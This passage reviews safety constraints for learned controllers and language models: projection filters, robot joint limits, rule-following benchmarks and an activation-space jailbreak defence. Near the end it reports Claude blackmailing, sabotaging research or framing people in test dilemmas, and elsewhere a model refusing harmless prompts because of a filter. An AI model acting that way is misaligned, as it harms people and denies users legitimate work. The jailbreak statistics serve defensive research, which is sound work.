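Zhang and colleagues later trained a network that sets the weights for a racing car. In tests on a full-size car, the car got through corners with puddles in all four trials with the network's weights and spun in all four with hand-tuned weights. These trials do not show what smoothing contributed, because the network had been trained on simulated puddles and the researchers did not train a version with hard limits for comparison.

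### Small errors at an active limit

A barrier also keeps the teacher slightly inside its limits, which may matter more for safety than rounding the kinks. Suppose a learner copies the clipped map with random errors spread evenly between −0.001 and 0.001. Whenever a limit is active, the teacher's action lies exactly on it, so the learner breaks the limit half the time. If tasks are spread evenly from −2 to 2, a limit is active in half of them, so the learner breaks one in a quarter of all tasks. Errors a hundred times as large would raise this only to about 26%. The violation rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a network has learned a policy.

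Having several active limits makes this worse, as it did in the power-grid predictions. If four actions are each at a limit and their errors are independent, all four stay within their limits only 6% of the time.

One remedy is a safety margin, such as Li and You's tighter action limits. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also tightens the limits on the state, because an error in one action affects later states.

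### Correcting the action after the network

Another remedy is a *safety filter*, which changes unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. Many filters use a *projection*, which replaces the proposed action with the closest safe one. Suppose two motors share a power budget, so that $u_1\ge0$, $u_2\ge0$ and $u_1+u_2\le1$.

1. The network proposes $(0.9,\,0.5)$, which exceeds the budget by 0.4.
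2. The shortest way back to the line $u_1+u_2=1$ is to reduce both actions by 0.2, which gives $(0.7,\,0.3)$.
3. Neither action is negative, so $(0.7,\,0.3)$ is the closest safe action.

If the network proposes $(1.3,\,0.1)$, the second step gives $(1.1,\,-0.1)$, which breaks another limit. The closest safe action is the corner $(1,\,0)$, where both limits are active.

Projection is a quadratic program with its own critical regions, seven in this example, but the network no longer has to reproduce them. For the box of limits on ten actions, the network could output the task unchanged, which is a map with one piece, and the projection would produce all 59,049 regions. If the number of pieces makes safe policies hard to learn, projection should help a lot. Projection onto a convex safe set also never increases the error in imitating a safe teacher.

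### Robots trained only on safe demonstrations

*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested constraint enforcement on two large robot policies, π0.5 and Fast-WAM. Both use flow matching to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and in these experiments they controlled two simulated arms. Ma and colleagues trained them on 300 successful demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as hanging up a mug. Each joint's limits were its lowest and highest positions in the demonstrations, so the training data satisfied every limit.

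Even so, π0.5 stayed within all the limits in only 51% of time steps on average, and Fast-WAM in 23%. On the shoe-placing task, the figures were 20% and 6%, although both policies completed the task at least 90% of the time.

Safe training data alone evidently do not produce a safe policy, but the choice of limits probably explains much of the result. For the shoe task, seven of the 24 limits round to 0.000, presumably because joints rest there. If a joint rests at its limit, even the slightest error in the wrong direction violates that limit, and four such joints would be enough to reduce the share of safe steps to 6%.

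With enforcement, every step was safe. The table shows how often π0.5 then completed its tasks, on average.

| Enforcement | Position limits | Position and speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.25% | 75.25% |
| Projection while generating the action | 74.75% | 76.25% |
| Clipping the finished action | 77.25% | 76.75% |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.25% | 81.50% |

Clipping made π0.5 completely safe without reducing its success rate, so its unsafe actions were probably very close to safe ones that worked just as well. This suggests that π0.5 made small errors at the limits rather than failing to learn the pieces of the policy. Projection did reduce Fast-WAM's success rate, from 83% to about 76%, while ActSafeGuard kept it at 82% to 83%.

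ActSafeGuard applies its correction during training too. It builds each action in 10 or 20 small steps from a safe starting point and shortens any step that would cross a limit. In the motor example, suppose the current point is $(0.3,\,0.3)$ and the network proposes a step of $(0.6,\,0.2)$. The full step would use 0.8 of the budget, but only 0.4 is left, so the method takes half the step and stops at $(0.6,\,0.4)$. ActSafeGuard's three-point lead over clipping under position limits could be due to chance, since there were only 100 trials per task.

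### When the correction blocks learning

Projection can hide the network's mistakes from the training process. The proposals $(0.9,\,0.5)$ and $(1.0,\,0.6)$ both become $(0.7,\,0.3)$, so the network gets no signal that the second is worse. With ActSafeGuard, training can similarly miss a change in a step's length, but a change in its direction still moves the point where the step meets the limit.

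Ma and colleagues tested how much this signal matters by treating the shortening factor as a constant when they computed gradients. Every action remained safe, but with position and speed limits, success on the shoe task fell from 98% to 3%. Training probably kept pushing the policy toward longer steps, which the correction then shortened again. On a cup-placing task with only position limits, success fell from 97% to 95%. Under the same constraints, enforced equally strictly, a policy's success can therefore depend heavily on whether the training gradients account for the correction.

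Abrupt corrections can cause similar trouble for agents that learn by trial and error. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a filter that switches to a safe backup controller at a threshold with AutoSafe, which blends in the backup gradually as danger increases. On a simulated quadcopter, the abrupt filter had an average return of 17.5 with 50 violations, while AutoSafe had a return of 741 with none. On a glucose-control task, neither had any violations and the abrupt filter did slightly better.

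Another experiment varied how much the task conflicted with the backup controller, which always steered a cart to position 0. When the task was to reach 0.1 or 0.2 metres instead, the agent with the abrupt filter stopped reducing its need for corrections after about 20,000 steps, while the agent with AutoSafe kept improving. This supports the idea that sharp switching harms learning. But AutoSafe also intervenes earlier, so its agent gets more help from a controller that is already safe.

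*An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) combines a log barrier in the training loss with a safety filter as the network's last layer. It recommends giving the teacher the filter's constraint as well, so the network does not learn actions the filter will reject.

### Correcting actions during training

A network that learns to stay within the limits doesn't need a filter at run time. The usual approach adds a penalty for violations to the training loss. Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022), in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*, trained policies this way without a teacher, by following the gradients of cost and penalties through a model of the system. Their safety guarantees are probabilistic.

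Such a penalty is zero inside the limits, so it pulls an action back only after the action has crossed a limit. With a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda(u-1)^2$ above the clipped map's upper limit, the best action at $t=3$ is $(3+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is 1.18 for $\lambda=10$ and 1.02 for $\lambda=100$. Both values exceed the limit of 1, whereas a barrier would keep the action below it.

In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) train a network for performance and safety in separate steps. Their method takes one training step towards the teacher's actions, or towards a lower cost if there is no teacher, and then several steps that move the network's actions towards their projections onto the safe set. They first tested it on a double integrator, with a network that plans 20 moves ahead.

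| Training | Distance from the best safe plan | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 4.24 | 58% |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 0.39 | 49% |
| Penalty, weight 100 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Penalty, weight 1,000 | 0.19 | 1% |
| Alternating, fewest safety steps | 0.18 | 0% |
| Alternating, most safety steps | 0.14 | 0% |

The network closest to the best safe plan broke a limit in 10% of episodes, while networks slightly further away broke none. The constraints were the same for all of these networks, so the number of regions cannot explain the differences.

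The main test was a simulated race on an L-shaped track. The teacher was an MPC controller that itself often left the track. During training, the learner drove and the teacher supplied the actions it would have taken in the learner's place.

| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Teacher with a run-time filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Copy of the teacher | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
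| Copy of the filtered teacher | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

None of the networks had a filter at run time. The copy of the filtered teacher still broke limits, although the teacher never did. π0.5 also broke limits after training on safe demonstrations. The alternating method needed large enough safety steps, and with smaller ones, 12.7% of episodes still had violations.

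Cao and Borrelli traced the improvement to the training data. The filter corrected the network at only 6% to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps, and most of the resulting change affected actions that were already safe. They then trained a new network on data from one run of the alternating method, using plain imitation with no safety steps. It had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for a network trained on data from a plain run. The 30.6% rate is twice that of the original copies, so retraining adds noise, but the gap is still large.

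An ordinary network could therefore learn a mostly safe policy under the same constraints once it had examples from the right states. This agrees with the power-grid results on sampling by active set and is evidence against the idea that the policy has too many pieces to learn.

### Actions that are safe now but lead to a dead end

A projection's safety depends on the safe set it uses. Suppose a cart is heading for a wall at position 10. At each step, its whole-number speed can change by at most 1, and it then moves forward by the new speed. At position 3 with speed 3, it can speed up to 4 and reach position 7 without breaking a limit. It can then slow down only to 3, which takes it to 10, and then to 2, which takes it into the wall. If it had stayed at speed 3, it would have reached 6 and could have stopped at 9.

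A filter that checks only the next position would allow the speed of 4. To prevent the crash, the filter has to keep the cart in a *control invariant set*, a set of states the agent can always stay in by choosing suitable actions. Cao and Borrelli approximate this by accepting an action only if braking and steering back to the centre line afterwards would keep the car on the track for 15 predicted steps, which requires a model of the car. The joint limits in Ma and colleagues' experiments involve no such prediction, but someone had to specify them by hand or derive them from demonstrations before a projection could enforce them.

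At an obstacle, projection can jump from one side to the other, as a mixture policy does and a continuous network cannot. But it moves the action to whichever side is closer to the network's output, and that side may lead to a dead end.

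## Language-model agents given more and more rules

Text tasks have no formula for critical regions, because a written request has no cost function or list of inequalities. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two requests, so the steepness of a language model's policy has no clear meaning. The closest evidence is how models behave as they are given more rules.

A rule can be called active for a request if deleting it would change the right action for that request. For example, the phone-number rule in Slutzky and colleagues' customer-records experiment is active for a request with a nine-digit number and inactive for one with ten digits. Seven such rules allow up to 128 combinations of active rules, and the requests that share a combination roughly correspond to a critical region.

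Benchmarks usually count all the rules in the prompt, not just the active ones, and the two counts can differ a lot. For example, a rule that bans a random word from an essay on renewable energy is usually inactive, because most essays would have left that word out anyway.

### What independent failures predict

If a model meets each of $k$ rules independently with probability $p$, it meets all of them with probability $p^k$, as with the predicted limits on a power grid.

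| Success per rule | 5 rules | 20 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Complete success becomes rarer as rules are added, even if the rules don't affect one another. Only a larger drop than expected from independent rules suggests that they interact.

Averages can hide such a drop. Suppose a model meets 100% of rules on easy prompts and 80% on hard ones, with equally many of each, so that it averages 90%. For ten rules, the formula predicts that 35% of responses will meet all of them, but the true figure is 55%. Results pooled over unequal prompts or models also tend to exceed the prediction for this reason.

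It also matters whether researchers measure $p$ for each rule alone or alongside the others. If each of 20 rules has a success rate of 99% alone but 90% alongside the other 19, the chance of meeting all 20 falls from 82% to 12%. The rules have made one another harder to follow, even though the failures within each response can still be independent.

### Thousands of required words

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced the IFScale benchmark in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* A model has to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given all 500.

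That score is out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 article from Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, repeated the test on newer models. These models included all 500 words, so Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 to find their limits. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000. Some failures had causes other than losing track of the list. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some prompts because combinations of words triggered a safety filter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output budget on reasoning before it wrote any report.

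A 500-word vocabulary allows about $3\times10^{150}$ lists of words to include, and a training set can cover only a tiny fraction of them. But including "revenue" barely interferes with including "logistics", so a model can handle any list one word at a time, much as a small network can clip each of ten actions separately.

The 99% score counts words, not complete reports. With 5,000 words, it leaves about 50 missing.

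### Rules of different kinds

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to 12 rules drawn from 36 types, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. A program checked whether the models followed each rule. GPT-5.5 did best, but it met all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

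With eight rules, the models met each one 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. Vasileva attributes the drop to failures accumulating across rules, not to rules interfering with each other. The main evidence is that, across 601 pairs of rules, the correlation between failing one rule and failing the other averaged only 0.067 on a scale from −1 to 1. The strongest correlations were between rules that the same mistake breaks. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a rule on sentence count and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a word.

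However, the models met a rule 71% of the time when it was the only one and 41% of the time when it was one of eight, so adding rules evidently made each one harder to meet. The low correlations show that failures within a response are spread almost at random, but this can also happen when every rule is harder to meet because of the others.

The correlations are medians across models, so they can hide exceptions. DeepSeek V4 Pro met 22.4% of individual rules and all the rules in 22.4% of prompts. These equal rates suggest that many of its responses failed every rule, as happens when a model reaches its output limit before finishing. When Vasileva reran the model with a larger output budget, the number of rules at which it fell below half rose from three to five.

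As rules were added, compliance with structural rules, such as a fixed number of sentences, fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about words. Vasileva attributes this to models having to keep track of a structural rule throughout the response. Models may also have kept following some word rules because those rules were rarely active. They obeyed a ban on a given word 98% of the time when it was the only rule and 90% of the time over all prompts, but the experiment did not measure how often they would have avoided the word without the ban.

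### A drop larger than independence predicts

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave models up to 160 rules for writing a short essay. Five rules, the same in every prompt, set the word-count range, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows how often each model met every rule. The figures in brackets are the rates predicted from the model's score with ten rules, assuming failures are independent.

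| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% (88%) | 24% (77%) | 0% (60%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% (84%) | 31% (71%) | 2% (51%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% (72%) | 12% (52%) | 0% (27%) |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% (53%) | 10% (28%) | 0% (8%) |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% (35%) | 9% (12%) | 1% (1%) |

Qwen 27B stayed close to the prediction, but the stronger models fell far below it. The predictions are probably too low, because they are based on the added word rules being as hard as the first ten rules, half of which were structural. The stronger models' true shortfall is therefore probably larger.

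Eliav also checked the five fixed rules separately and found the same collapse by the time the prompt had 80 rules. Since these five rules never changed, the added ones must have made them harder to meet. One plausible reason is that each required word uses up part of the word limit. IFScale has no comparable limit, which may be why models could include thousands of words there. Nobody has tested this explanation, for instance by removing the word limit from Eliav's prompts.

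### Long prompts, forgetting and conflicts

Prompt length probably doesn't explain Eliav's result. In a second experiment, the same models had to find single facts in an invented encyclopedia. They almost always answered correctly with prompts of up to about 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is far longer than a list of 80 short rules. But finding one fact is easier than acting on 80 rules at once, so a long list could still distract a model that can read all of it.

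*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether language models forget earlier rules. The benchmark spreads up to three formatting rules over a conversation in which the user writes four to ten messages. The 14 models followed rules from the first message as often as rules from the last, and the length of the conversation made no difference. Forgetting may matter in conversations longer than these, since *ComplexIF* cites another benchmark in which accuracy fell over 50 messages.

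The models completed fewer tasks when given more rules, averaging 33.4% with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. If failures were independent and occurred at the single-rule rate, the models would have completed only 11.2% of tasks with two rules and 3.7% with three, so the averages show no sign of harmful interaction between rules. But the averages mix strong and weak models, and Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts. This filter would have removed many of the rule sets that interact badly.

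A rule's position within a single document also seems to matter little. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared five positions in the rule files that coding agents read. It detected no effect, although the test could have missed a small one.

Models also do worse with more rules even when the rules don't conflict. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) added between one and ten compatible rules to each of 216 writing tasks. All ten models they tested, which are now old, did worse as rules were added, although the tasks stayed the same. In a similar test with programming problems, style rules hardly affected how often the code worked. The models could still do the task, but they broke a rule more often as the number of rules grew.

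Conflicts between rules may be common in practice. Vasileva used a program to reject incompatible rule sets, and it rejected about 32% of random sets of four rules and 98% of sets of twelve. Some prompts contained a deliberate contradiction, such as banning the letter "e" while requiring the word "telephone". Models generally used the required word and broke the ban. A conflicting request might override a safety ban in the same way, but these tests used only harmless rules.

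### Agents that work under company policies

Agents need to recognise when a rule applies and know how to follow it. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 real applications, with about 12 rules per instruction. The best model at the time followed every rule in fewer than 30% of the instructions. A model that met each rule independently 90% of the time would do about as well, so the low score alone is not evidence that the rules interact. Models made particularly many errors on rules that apply only under certain conditions. They also did worse on longer instructions, but this may be because longer instructions contain more rules.

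*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested web agents on 375 office tasks under policies such as asking before deleting a record. The three agents all ran on GPT-4o, so their scores do not describe current systems. On average, they completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. The rate of completion without a violation was 18.2% on tasks with one policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more. The overall completion rate was nearly the same regardless of the number of policies.

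If the agents completed about 24.3% of tasks throughout, they obeyed a single policy in 75% of completed tasks. If they obeyed each of five policies independently at that rate, they would complete 5.7% of tasks safely. Levy and colleagues observed 7.1%, so the decline is no larger than independent failures would produce.

Many of the policies were probably never active. Levy and colleagues suggest that rules about restricted areas apply late in a task, at a stage the agents seldom reached. One agent had a small gap between total and safe completions mainly because it rarely reached a point where a policy applied. A more capable agent would reach more of these situations, so more rules could become active even if the written list stayed the same.

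### Linear safety boundaries inside a model

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, come closer to the geometry of critical regions. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called *representations*. Their method, the Safety Polytope, looks for boundaries between safe and unsafe text among these numbers:

1. A small added layer with ReLU units turns the representation $h$ into a list of features $f(h)$.
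2. Training on texts labelled safe or unsafe produces $K$ linear limits of the form $\phi_k^\top f(h)\le\xi_k$. The features that satisfy all of them form a polytope, and each limit is one of its sides, or *facets*.
3. If the representation breaks a limit while the model is writing, the method searches for a nearby representation that satisfies all of them, and the model continues from there.

Chen and colleagues tested a safety filter that corrects the model's internal numbers instead of its finished action. They used nine kinds of attack that try to provoke harmful answers. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama2-7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral-8B and from 27.57% to 11.81% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, but the corrected Ministral model could produce incoherent text under many attacks.

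Chen and colleagues also varied the number of facets from one to 50. Protection improved up to 20 or 30 facets and then levelled off, and many facets were rarely active during training. Thirty facets allow about a billion combinations of broken and unbroken limits, but the method never had to learn each one separately.

The facets separate safe text from unsafe text but do not determine the right answer on either side, so they are not borders between critical regions. The researchers chose the number of facets, so it does not measure how many boundaries the model itself uses. The boundaries are straight only in the features of the added layer, whose ReLU units can bend them in the original representation. Attacks on Ministral succeeded 51.5% of the time without this layer and 1.7% with it, so straight boundaries in the model's own representation were not enough for that model.

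### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

Lists of rules and examples of good behaviour leave the model to work out what to do in new cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to teach the reasons as well. Claude Sonnet 4 was given fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often it took these actions after different kinds of further training.

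| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with reasoning, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples differed greatly from the test. In the examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it, whereas in the test the model itself had to act. Kutasov and colleagues then ran a separate automated audit for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall.

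The advice examples did not succeed only because their situations were unfamiliar. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. The rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the reasons given for it, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons. The two sets of similar dilemmas are a cleaner test because the researchers filtered both to keep only good actions.

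The customer-records agent learned from actions alone, which may therefore partly explain the poor transfer of safe behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues did not vary the number of rules, so it is still unclear whether reasons help more as rules are added.
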